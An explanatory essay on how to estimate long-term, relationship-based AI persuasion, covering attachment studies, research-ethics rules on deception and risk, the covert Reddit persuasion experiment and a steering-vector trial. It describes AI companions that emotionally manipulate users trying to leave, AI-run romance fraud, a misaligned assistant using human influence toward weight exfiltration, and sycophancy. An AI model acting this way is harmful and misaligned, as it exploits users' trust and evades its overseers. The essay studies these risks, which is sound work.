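# Estimating long-term, relationship-based AI persuasion when the decisive experiment would be unethical

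## What long-term AI persuasion is and what would have to be measured

Long-horizon persuasion builds up over repeated conversations, across weeks or months. With an AI system, the worry is that a user comes to like it or rely on it, and that this bond gives its suggestions more influence than they would have had on the first day. Many people already use AI in ways that could lead to such a bond. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Measuring directly how much such a bond can harm someone would require creating one under false pretences and then using it to do harm. Researchers largely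 cannot do that, so anyone who needs an estimate has to assemble it from studies of parts of the process.

In a hypothetical case, a recently divorced man starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings. For six weeks it asks about his day, remembers his daughter's name and tells him that it looks forward to their talks. In the seventh week it recommends an investment. He moves £8,000 of savings into it and loses all of it. We can't tell from his story alone whether the six weeks mattered, because he might have taken the same tip from a stranger or an advertisement. To estimate long-term persuasion, we would have to measure how much the six weeks of conversation added to the recommendation's effect on him.

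### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion is influence through communication that changes what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which Kiener defines in *Coercion* as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, is not a form of persuasion.

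The chatbot in the example could use any of these. If it describes the fund's fees and record accurately and the man weighs them, it persuades him rationally, even though he ends up poorer. If it tells him it would be hurt if he ignored its advice, it manipulates him, even if everything it says about the fund is true. It would deceive him by inventing returns, and coerce him by threatening to forward his confidences to his ex-wife.

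Real conversations often combine these, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client's body. Philosophers also disagree about where manipulation begins. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each account has trouble with some ordinary cases. Guilt trips and nagging are usually obvious to their target, and charming someone into wanting to please you need not involve a trick. The difficulty of classifying charm matters here because a companionable chatbot offers something like it.

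The boundary matters less for measurement than it might seem, provided the process is kept separate from the result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm, the damage manipulation does by undermining someone's deliberation whatever happens next, from outcome harm, which requires that the person change a belief or an action to their own detriment. In its nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behavior changed. Studies therefore need to measure outcomes directly, such as what people do with their savings, and not infer them from the number of guilt trips in a transcript.

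His transfer is a high-stakes behaviour, meaning an act that exposes a person to a real loss of money, health, safety or relationships. Most experiments instead measure a stand-in outcome, an act that risks little or no such loss.

### What counts as attachment

Attachment is an emotional bond, shown for example by distress at separation and by seeking comfort from the partner. Attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and caregivers, sets a stricter standard with four markers. The person stays close to the attachment figure, suffers when it is absent, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, and uses it as a secure base for exploring the world.

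Researchers disagree about whether bonds with AI meet that standard. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four markers, though he grants that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. His evidence includes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika rated their relationship with the AI as closer than any human relationship except that with a family member. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a 12-study review led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, which found that the bonds can be personally meaningful but that the studies do not show attachment in the full sense. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) similarly does not count a bond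 as attachment, however close it is, without evidence that the partner works as a safe haven and a secure base.

Someone estimating persuasion can leave much of this dispute unresolved. People give money to friends they merely like and follow the advice of doctors they have no feelings for. Trust without affection may have the same effect as attachment, so the causal question has to cover both. The dispute does affect how to interpret a result. Kirk and colleagues use separation distress as their core measure of attachment, asking users each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. A high score is evidence for one of the four markers, but little evidence about the others.

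### A chain of three links

The man's story breaks down into three causal claims:

- Link 1: repeated contact produces attachment or trust.
- Link 2: attachment or trust raises compliance, meaning that the person does what the AI asks.
- Link 3: compliance extends to requests that cost the person a lot.

Link 1 has the strongest experimental support. Kirk and colleagues had participants talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some talked with relationship-seeking AI, a model that behaves in ways that encourage people to treat it as a social partner, such as expressing feelings or claiming personal experience. Others talked with versions that the researchers had made cold and formal. Separation distress was about 6 points higher on a 0 to 100 scale with the relationship-seeking versions. The effect was real but modest, in a sample drawn to resemble the general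 population.

There is less evidence on whether trust leads to compliance. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI posing as human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) agreed when the AI asked, and four (18%) when the human did. Participants also reported more trust in the AI. The experiment shows that an AI can be better than a briefly trained human at building rapport and then getting someone to comply. It is unclear how much of the gap came from trust, because both partners spent the week building rapport and no one received the request without it. The partners also recommended different apps, under different pretexts.

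Installing an app takes a minute and the user can delete it afterwards, so we can't tell from the app result whether a bond would have more or less effect on a request for £8,000. The effect may shrink as the stakes rise, because a large request may prompt people to check with a relative or a bank. Or it may grow, because people grant small favours even to strangers but would refuse a stranger a large one.

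A person may also comply with a request that requires sacrifice because the argument for it was good or because they were desperate, even with no bond to the AI. Any estimate of relationship-based persuasion has to exclude those cases.

### Three ways the chain could do harm

In the case of *romance fraud*, a criminal runs an AI agent that poses as an admirer, builds trust over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. With human operators, the whole chain works on some people: Gressel and colleagues report losses that often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their week-long experiment suggests that an AI can manage the early stages too. Link 3 is the most uncertain, because fraudsters still reserve the final extraction of money for experienced humans, and the researchers had no reports of an AI running a fraud from start to finish. The known losses also come from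 people whom the fraudsters selected for loneliness, low scepticism and money, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary person would respond.

*A companion product.* Nobody needs to break the law in this model. A company earns more when attachment keeps users from leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, describes products that coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and advanced the relationship without being asked. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, and reports that such tactics kept people in a general sample engaged for longer.

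Attachment is common in this setting, but nobody has established whether it is what makes these appeals work (link 2). De Freitas predicts that attached users will respond more to a companion's simulated distress, but leaves this for future experiments to test. Unlike the divorced man's losses, the losses here would accumulate through subscriptions, hours and neglected friends, with no single request large enough to alarm anyone.

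*A misaligned assistant* pursues an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended. The user has come to defer to it, though they may feel no affection for it. An AI may need a person to do what it cannot do itself. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats influence over people as a step in many larger disaster scenarios, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) leaving the developer's control.

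*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best view of how people defer to AI in ordinary use. The study used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Some users asked the assistant's permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Severe cases were rare, though more frequent than one conversation in ten thousand. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. Among conversations that already carried a substantial risk, signs of actual harm were most strongly associated with attachment to the assistant and with treating it as an authority.

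Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not harmful in itself, and people sensibly defer to doctors. Link 1 looks the weakest for this threat model, because privacy limits confined the researchers to single conversations. They could not follow a person from casual use to submission, and people who submitted may already have been inclined to do so. Link 3 is another candidate, since the regretted messages were very different from a request to disable a safeguard, and the assistant had no hidden aim in drafting them.

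### The experiment that would settle it

If researchers could ignore ethics, they would recruit several thousand adults, including lonely and recently bereaved people, and tell them it was a study of conversation. One group would talk every day for six months with a relationship-seeking AI, and another would do the same with a polite, impersonal one. A third group would have no contact until the final week. An AI would then advise everyone to put savings into the same investment, which the researchers knew would fail.

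Chance would decide who joined which group, which is called random assignment, and a study that uses it is a randomised trial. Because the groups start out alike on average, researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. Kirk and colleagues found that people in their four-week study were far more likely to say goodbye to the AI than people in a parallel study who had talked to it once. They decline to call the difference causal because chance had not decided who entered which study.

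The control group, the people who do not receive the treatment, has to be chosen carefully. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards slanted towards one option, as their chatbot was, so that a difference between the groups would not simply reflect one-sided information. In the imagined experiment, *r* is the share of the relationship-seeking group who invest, *i* is the share of the impersonal group and *n* is the share of those with no earlier contact. The total effect of six months with a relationship-seeking AI is *r* − *n*. This is the sum of *i* − *n*, the effect of familiarity, and *r* − *i*, the effect of the relationship-seeking behaviour. If the shares were 12%, 7% and 5%, the total effect would be 7 percentage points, 5 of them from relationship-seeking.

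Even this would leave link 2 partly unresolved. Random assignment determines who talks to the warm AI but not who grows attached to it, and those who do may be lonelier or more suggestible to begin with. Comparing attached and unattached people within one group would therefore reintroduce the bias that random assignment removes.

The features that make the experiment informative also make it objectionable. Informed consent requires that people learn what a study involves and what it risks, and then agree freely. Participants who knew the aim would guard against the recommendation, so the researchers would have to hide the risk that matters most. The experiment would also make participants lose savings, and Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible. Researchers could secretly hold the money and pay it back without invalidating the measurement,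 since participants need only believe that their savings are at stake. But someone who thinks the savings are gone may borrow, or fall out with a spouse, before the refund arrives. The months of contact can also cause distress. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model.

An ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB), would almost certainly reject such an experiment under its legal tests. Boards do sometimes allow concealment if researchers debrief participants, telling them afterwards what was hidden and why. Gressel and colleagues obtained approval on that basis. Their board judged the study to be of minimal risk, meaning expected harm no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. To gain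 approval, they limited the study to a week instead of months, kept conversations platonic, used a harmless app in place of an investment, and screened out anyone in severe distress. The screening was reasonable, but it may have excluded some of the people fraudsters would most want to target.

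## Deciding whether a study may be run

Before a study with human participants begins, an ethics board reads its protocol, the written plan of what researchers will do and what they will tell participants. American boards take most of their questions from two documents published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Belmont Report (1979), by a national commission, sets out ethical principles for research on people. The Common Rule, a federal regulation, turns those principles into conditions that a board can check, and HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives its current wording. Neither document prohibits deception or risk, but combining the two causes trouble for research on long-horizon persuasion.

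### The board's questions

The board first decides whether the Common Rule covers the study. The rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Many universities hold their other studies to the same standard.

Some studies are exempt from most of the requirements, including those of benign behavioural interventions with adults who agree to take part. The intervention must be "brief in duration", harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. One of the regulation's examples is asking people to divide a small sum of cash from the researchers between themselves and someone else.

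Short experiments on AI persuasion can qualify for exemption. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how seven leading models affected the political views of 19,145 people, and Yale's ethics board ruled the study exempt. The board at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also exempted the study reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), in which an AI argued in favour of conspiracy theories. The regulation sets no numerical limit for "brief", but it would be hard to count four weeks of daily conversation as brief, and impossible to count six months.

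If the study isn't exempt, the board assesses its risks. Researchers must minimise them, and any remaining risk must be reasonable relative to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge. Researchers must also select participants fairly, with special care for people who are easy to pressure. The board should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings as a risk of the research. For instance, it shouldn't reject a study of AI friendship on the grounds that fraudsters might learn from the results.

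The board also has to decide whether the study's risk is minimal. Under the Common Rule, this means that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations.

Researchers must also normally obtain consent, after explaining the purpose of the study, how long it will last, what will happen and any reasonably foreseeable risks. A board can alter consent, by leaving out or changing some of the required items, or waive it altogether. Even when a board alters consent, people are still entitled to whatever information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to join. Someone about to spend six months confiding in an AI would want to know that researchers plan to use the friendship to sell him an investment. On a literal reading, a board could let the researchers withhold this only by waiving consent entirely.

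The same conditions apply to altering informed consent and to waiving it. The research must involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the change, and the change must not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards. Studies that use identifiable private data must meet a further condition.

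Under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as they can, and then let participants withdraw their data.

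Under the British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics*, deception is inappropriate if participants are likely to respond with discomfort, anger or objections when they learn of it. This test is in one respect harder to pass than the American ones, since people can be angry about a deception that did them no harm.

### Why covert influence and serious loss cannot go together

The case against the decisive experiment is a short argument:

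1. Influencing people covertly requires deceiving them.
2. Deceiving them requires altering or waiving their consent.
3. A board may alter or waive consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk.
4. A serious loss is more than minimal risk.

It follows that no study under the Common Rule can combine covert influence with a serious loss. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to run the experiment has to show that one of the premises is false.

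Covert influence counts as deception for a review board. The Common Rule's provision on deception covers participants who are "unaware of or misled" about a study's nature or purposes, so it applies even when a researcher only withholds the aim. But influence need not be covert. In the conspiracy study, the AI persuaded many participants even though they knew they were talking to an AI and the consent form had warned them that some of the information might be inaccurate.

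In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) found that open persuasion had a larger effect than covert persuasion. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

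That comparison doesn't show that researchers can study attachment without secrecy. The open conversation concentrated on the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening to raise it, so the two groups differed in how much argument they heard as well as in what they knew. A warning also probably does more damage in a study of trust, because people can still find an argument convincing after hearing that it is one-sided, but it is much harder to rely on a friend after learning that the friendship exists to test whether you will hand over money.

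The experiment's deception would require altered consent even if a board accepted "we are studying how people make decisions with AI over time" as a full explanation of the purpose. The minimal-risk condition would therefore still apply. The Belmont Report allows that researchers can often tell people, truthfully, that they will reveal some features of the study only at the end. However, researchers must also describe the foreseeable risks, so an unaltered consent form would have to warn participants that they could lose their savings, and the experiment has to avoid that warning.

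The Common Rule states its minimal-risk condition explicitly, and the condition is stricter than its equivalent in the Belmont Report. The Belmont Report requires that the risks researchers leave undisclosed be no more than minimal, while the Common Rule requires this of the research as a whole. Suppose that researchers tell people they may lose up to £500, but not that a friendly AI will ask for it. That design could satisfy the Belmont condition, because participants know the risk. It would fail under the Common Rule if the board had to alter consent at all, because the study still carries more than minimal risk.

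The prohibition has exceptions. Studies of public benefit programmes that state or local officials run can go ahead without consent and without a minimal-risk finding. The head of a federal department may also waive parts of the rule if the alternative procedures are consistent with the Belmont principles. Neither exception looks promising for a study of AI friendship.

The remaining question is whether a serious loss exceeds minimal risk. The definition includes probability, and although people encounter scams every day, the chance of losing £8,000 to one on an ordinary day is very small. If 12% of a group invested on the AI's advice, as in the made-up figures for the ideal experiment, about one participant in eight would lose that much because researchers had arranged it. The definition is less helpful for smaller sums because it doesn't specify whose daily life sets the standard, and a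 £500 loss that merely upsets one person could leave another unable to pay the month's rent. A loss of £5 is almost certainly minimal, but somewhere between £5 and £8,000 boards have to use their judgement, and they may well disagree.

So the argument holds for serious losses where the rule applies. Research above minimal risk is still allowed, and the Common Rule specifically requires researchers conducting it to explain what compensation and treatment are available if someone is injured. Doctors test toxic cancer drugs on patients and infect healthy volunteers with malaria to try out vaccines, and both are lawful because the participants know what they are agreeing to. Covert influence over a long period can also be allowed, as Kalla's eight-week experiment shows, but his participants risked at most a changed opinion about economic policy.

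### Four protocols

Four invented protocols show where the limits fall.

- **A, open companionship.** Adults agree to talk with an AI companion every weekday for four weeks. They know that it may behave warmly and that the researchers will measure how attached they become.
- **B, a harmless favour.** Adults agree to a study of online conversation. For a week they chat with a friendly partner, without knowing that it is an AI or that it will end by asking them to do something harmless.
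- **C, a refunded transfer.** The week is the same, but the partner ends by asking for £500 of the participant's own money. The researchers hold the money and return it at the debriefing.
- **D, a real loss.** This is the same as C without the refund.

Protocol A is the easiest to approve. Because consent is complete, the board only needs to find that the risk is reasonable, not that it is minimal. It would still want the consent form to mention that people may come to miss the companion. It would also ask who is taking part. The Belmont Report warns against choosing participants because they are easy to manipulate, yet we would most like to know how lonely and bereaved people respond. Researchers could include them, but would have to justify doing so and add safeguards. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial is a study of this type.

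Protocol B needs altered consent, which is allowed only if the study poses minimal risk. A board can reasonably find that it does, as one did for the week-long deception study by Gressel and colleagues. Researchers have also withheld information from participants in brief studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), persuaders argued with people who had consented to take part but didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. An Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute both approved the study. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes falsely telling some participants that their AI partner was human, in conversations about harmless subjects such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) concealed the AI's incentive to steer the participant.

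Over a week of friendly conversation, some participants will ask their AI partner whether it is a real person, a problem that a ten-minute debate mostly avoids. The Belmont Report calls for truthful answers to direct questions about the research, so if the AI lies, the researchers have broken that rule, at least on a natural reading of it. If it tells the truth, the deception ends for that participant. A careful protocol would specify in advance what happens then, and the researchers would have to report how many participants they lost this way, since the most suspicious would be the first to go.

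Researchers might argue that Protocol C poses minimal risk because nobody ends up poorer, but that depends heavily on how long they keep the money, since participants can act on the loss before the refund arrives. If the researchers stop the experiment as soon as the participant confirms the transfer, the financial harm nearly disappears. A board could then seriously debate whether to approve the study, but it would have to consider more than money, and I would not be surprised if it refused.

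Protocol D fails the minimal-risk condition. It also exposes people to unnecessary risk, which researchers must avoid. They don't need to keep the money, because a secret refund wouldn't affect the measurement. The only other thing they could measure by keeping it is how people cope with having lost £500.

### What a refund and a debriefing leave behind

A refund doesn't undo the hours or days in which a participant thought the money was gone, or the shame of having to tell someone. Learning the truth can also hurt. A man who learns that his new friend was an AI following instructions loses the friend, and also learns that he would send £500 to someone he had known for a week. Some people wouldn't be upset and would find this useful to know, but others would trust themselves less or be slower to confide in the next person they meet.

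Debriefing is supposed to deal with such effects. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a textbook definition of debriefing that includes removing the possible harm of the deception. Debriefing seems to do this well when the harm is a false belief. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) told participants afterwards whether their persuader had been a human or an AI, and gave them the correct answers to quiz questions on which it might have misled them. In the conspiracy study, everyone who had heard an AI promote a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving, and this reversed the beliefs the AI had induced. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants a video and made them pass a comprehension quiz, which at least guards against clicking past the explanation.

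Attachment may not respond in the same way, because it isn't a belief that someone can correct. Users of companion apps already know that they are talking to software, and many feel close to it anyway. Telling participants that they were talking to an AI removes a bond only if the bond depended on believing it was a person. The debriefing might even make things worse, because it would upset participants while taking away the companion, and people commonly turn to a companion when they are upset.

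Researchers could soften this by reducing contact gradually, or by checking on people for some weeks afterwards. Under the American Psychological Association's 1982 principle on debriefing, which Athabasca University reproduces, investigators who delay the explanation take on a special responsibility to make sure that participants come to no harm. But a board has to judge the risk before the study starts, and nobody has shown that a debriefing can undo an attachment that researchers spent months creating. A long covert friendship could therefore exceed minimal risk even if it ended in a harmless request, and each added week makes Protocol B harder to approve.

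### Agreeing in advance to be deceived

One could reply that people can agree to be deceived. The exemption for benign interventions covers deceptive studies if participants agree beforehand to be unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purpose. The ethics board for *The Hidden Puppet Master* approved it on similar lines, as "authorized deception", with participants consenting at the start and receiving a full account of the hidden incentive at the end.

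People who give general permission to be misled have consented to the deception, but not to risks they weren't told about. Someone who agrees that the researchers may mislead him has not agreed to lose his savings. The Belmont Report forbids withholding information about risks to secure people's cooperation.

A more ambitious version would disclose the danger but hide the timing. Volunteers would join a register and agree that, at some point in the next two years, an AI might befriend them under false pretences and try to obtain up to £500, which they would get back. Employers who send their staff fake phishing emails use a milder form of this idea. This design comes closest to respecting participants while keeping the request a surprise. Its legality under the Common Rule would depend on whether the board regarded such an agreement as complete consent. If the board thought that hiding the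 timing and the identity of the AI altered consent, the study would again have to meet the minimal-risk condition.

The register would also distort the measurement. People who volunteer to be defrauded are likely to be confident that they would notice, and the lonely people most at risk may never sign up. Those who sign up would have reason to suspect every new acquaintance for two years. Both problems would probably make the measured effect smaller than the effect on an unsuspecting public, though some overconfident volunteers might be easier to deceive. A result would still be useful, but it would not settle how much a real attack could achieve.

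### Knowledge that could protect many people

A trial on 300 people, all of whom got their money back, might seem worth running if it led banks or AI companies to prevent a few hundred romance frauds. The rules require a board to consider the importance of the knowledge when it judges whether risks are reasonable. Under the Belmont Report, interests other than the participant's can sometimes justify a risk by themselves, so long as researchers have protected the participant's rights.

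The value of the knowledge is not among the conditions for altering or waiving consent. Under the Common Rule, the covert study may not exceed minimal risk, however useful it would be. One objection is that a rule with no exceptions will sometimes block a study that would have done much more good than harm. The defence is that researchers are poor judges of how important their own work is, and that the people who bear the risk never had the chance to refuse. The forbidden study may also add little. If banks would introduce the same delay on suspicious transfers with or without it, it has almost no protective value.

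A team at the University of Zurich acted on the argument from social value. Between November 2024 and March 2025, it used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The users did not know they were talking to AI or taking part in an experiment.

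The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. A generic reply used only the text of the post. A personalised reply also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another AI model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote sixteen candidate replies, ran a knockout tournament to pick the best, and posted it after a delay to look human.

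Many of the replies included invented personal histories. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal, professional or social identity. The researchers also used a model to profile users and falsely told it that these users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

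The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that people on this forum ask to hear opposing arguments. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the topic was important enough to justify it. The university at first also defended the study, calling the insights important and the risks minimal.

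Critics disagreed about the risk and about who was entitled to accept it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and pointed to the distressed reactions on the forum as evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum itself, which depends on members believing they are arguing with people. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

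It is unclear how much of what took place the ethics committee had approved. According to the extended abstract, the committee approved the study. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the committee had reviewed a project of four studies, one of which involved chatbots in online forums (Ho, 2025). The university told 404 Media that the committee had called that study exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the team switched from arguments based on values to personalised replies without seeking approval.

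American rules did not govern a Swiss study, but they help show where the defence is weak. Even if the risk was minimal, they would have allowed a waiver of consent only if the research could not practicably be done without the waiver. Telling each user in advance would have spoiled the experiment, but the researchers could have asked the moderators without spoiling it, because the moderators could have agreed without alerting any particular user. They might have refused, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. There were also other methods, such as OpenAI's, which used material from the same forum to test its models but had recruited testers evaluate the arguments instead of experimenting on unsuspecting users.

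The study's principal investigator received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

The knowledge was also less valuable than the defence assumed. The AI comments earned deltas at rates of 18% (personalised), 17% (generic) and 9% (trained on earlier winners), against 3% for human replies. But human replies were not randomly assigned to posts, so the comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among the three AI conditions. The team also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts it had commented on because they were later deleted, which could bias the rates if persuaded people were more or less likely to delete their posts. The accounts mostly made a single comment in each discussion (Jaidka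 and Ahmed count 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads), so nobody had time to form a relationship.

### Companies work under different rules

A company can make its companion app warmer for a random half of its users and measure the effect on subscriptions. The Common Rule doesn't cover this test if the company uses its own money and no other regulation applies. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), federal officials revising the rule considered extending it to clinical trials without federal funding but decided against it, so a privately funded test of a chatbot's tone also remains outside the rule.

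The best-known example is Facebook's study of emotional contagion, which became public in 2014. The company altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to test whether this affected their emotions. As Alpert and Adams recount, its defenders argued that the study complied with the data policy users had accepted. Accepting such a policy falls far short of informed consent, because the policy doesn't describe the experiment or let users decline it specifically.

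Review currently restricts the academics who would publish their findings more than the companies that would profit from them. Researchers sometimes complain that academic review is therefore pointless, because companies will run the tests anyway and users are no safer when universities abstain. The complaint has some merit, but it is at least as good an argument for reviewing companies as for exempting academics. A university study would also add its own harms without replacing any commercial test.

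Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their manipulation experiments under an internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics. The company has this committee by choice and could drop it. In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might well cover a companion app that persuaded its users to hand over their savings, but probably not one that kept them chatting for an extra half-hour each evening.

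Evidence about the effect of long-term AI relationships is therefore split between academic researchers and companies. Researchers can assign people to an AI companion and report the results, but they have to keep the stakes low or tell participants the study's purpose. Companies can observe millions of relationships over years, including users' real purchases, but they decide which results to share.

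## Running trials of several weeks with participants' consent

Several teams have now run trials roughly like the open trials that Protocol A describes. Their results are mainly evidence about link 1, the claim that repeated contact produces attachment or trust. Kirk and colleagues had the most participants and the most precise control over the AI's behaviour, so an estimate should start with their trial.

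### Controlling how warm the AI is

To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers have to vary it and keep the rest of the AI's behaviour the same. Kirk's team did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction. Researchers could also instruct a model to be friendly or formal, but participants can undo an instruction by asking the AI to talk like a close friend.

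A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a vector *v* on about 16,000 examples, each of which paired a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. Training adjusted *v* until adding it to the activations made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. During the trial, the activations *h* at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, became

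*h* + *λv*

where the multiplier *λ* sets the strength. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero the model behaves as Meta released it. Positive values make it joke, express feelings and claim experiences of its own, while negative values make it impersonal.

In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with *λ* and its replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only received instructions.

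However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they want to hear). As *λ* rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy.

### Four weeks of weekday conversations

Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. The study randomised how relationship-seeking each person's AI was, what kind of topic they discussed and whether the AI could remember earlier conversations. Half talked about their health, career or relationships, and the other half debated British policy with an AI that argued for a proposal. Participants rated the AI after every conversation and, on Fridays, answered questions about attachment. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and received another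 survey about a month later.

The researchers paid £12 an hour and removed people who failed attention and engagement checks before assigning anyone to a group. A "Report Harm" button let participants end a conversation and alert the team, though people pressed it only for technical faults. Each week ended with a debriefing and links to health advice or news coverage, and the study ended with a longer explanation of its aims and of relationships with AI. The button works for one participant at a time, so halting a whole trial requires a different rule, such as a limit, set beforehand, on how many participants may report severe distress.

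### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in some addictions people keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting also separate in how people respond to AI.

In the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0 to 100 scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and, to a slightly greater degree, grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

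Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants said how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week overall, and faster among people with warmer versions. People also felt better understood by the warm versions, by about 10 points, but this feeling faded over the month.

The sadness grew most in the last week, so the weekly figure mixes a growing bond with the reaction to its ending, and extending it in a straight line would be unreliable. At 2 points a week, six months of contact would add about 50 points on a 100-point scale, which is hard to believe.

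Sadness, liking and the wish for an AI companion in future all peaked at moderate warmth (*λ* = 0.5). The warmest version put some people off. The researchers also rated 100 models from many developers on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. A company that wanted attached users would not need an extreme persona, and some ordinary assistants may already be close to the most effective level of warmth.

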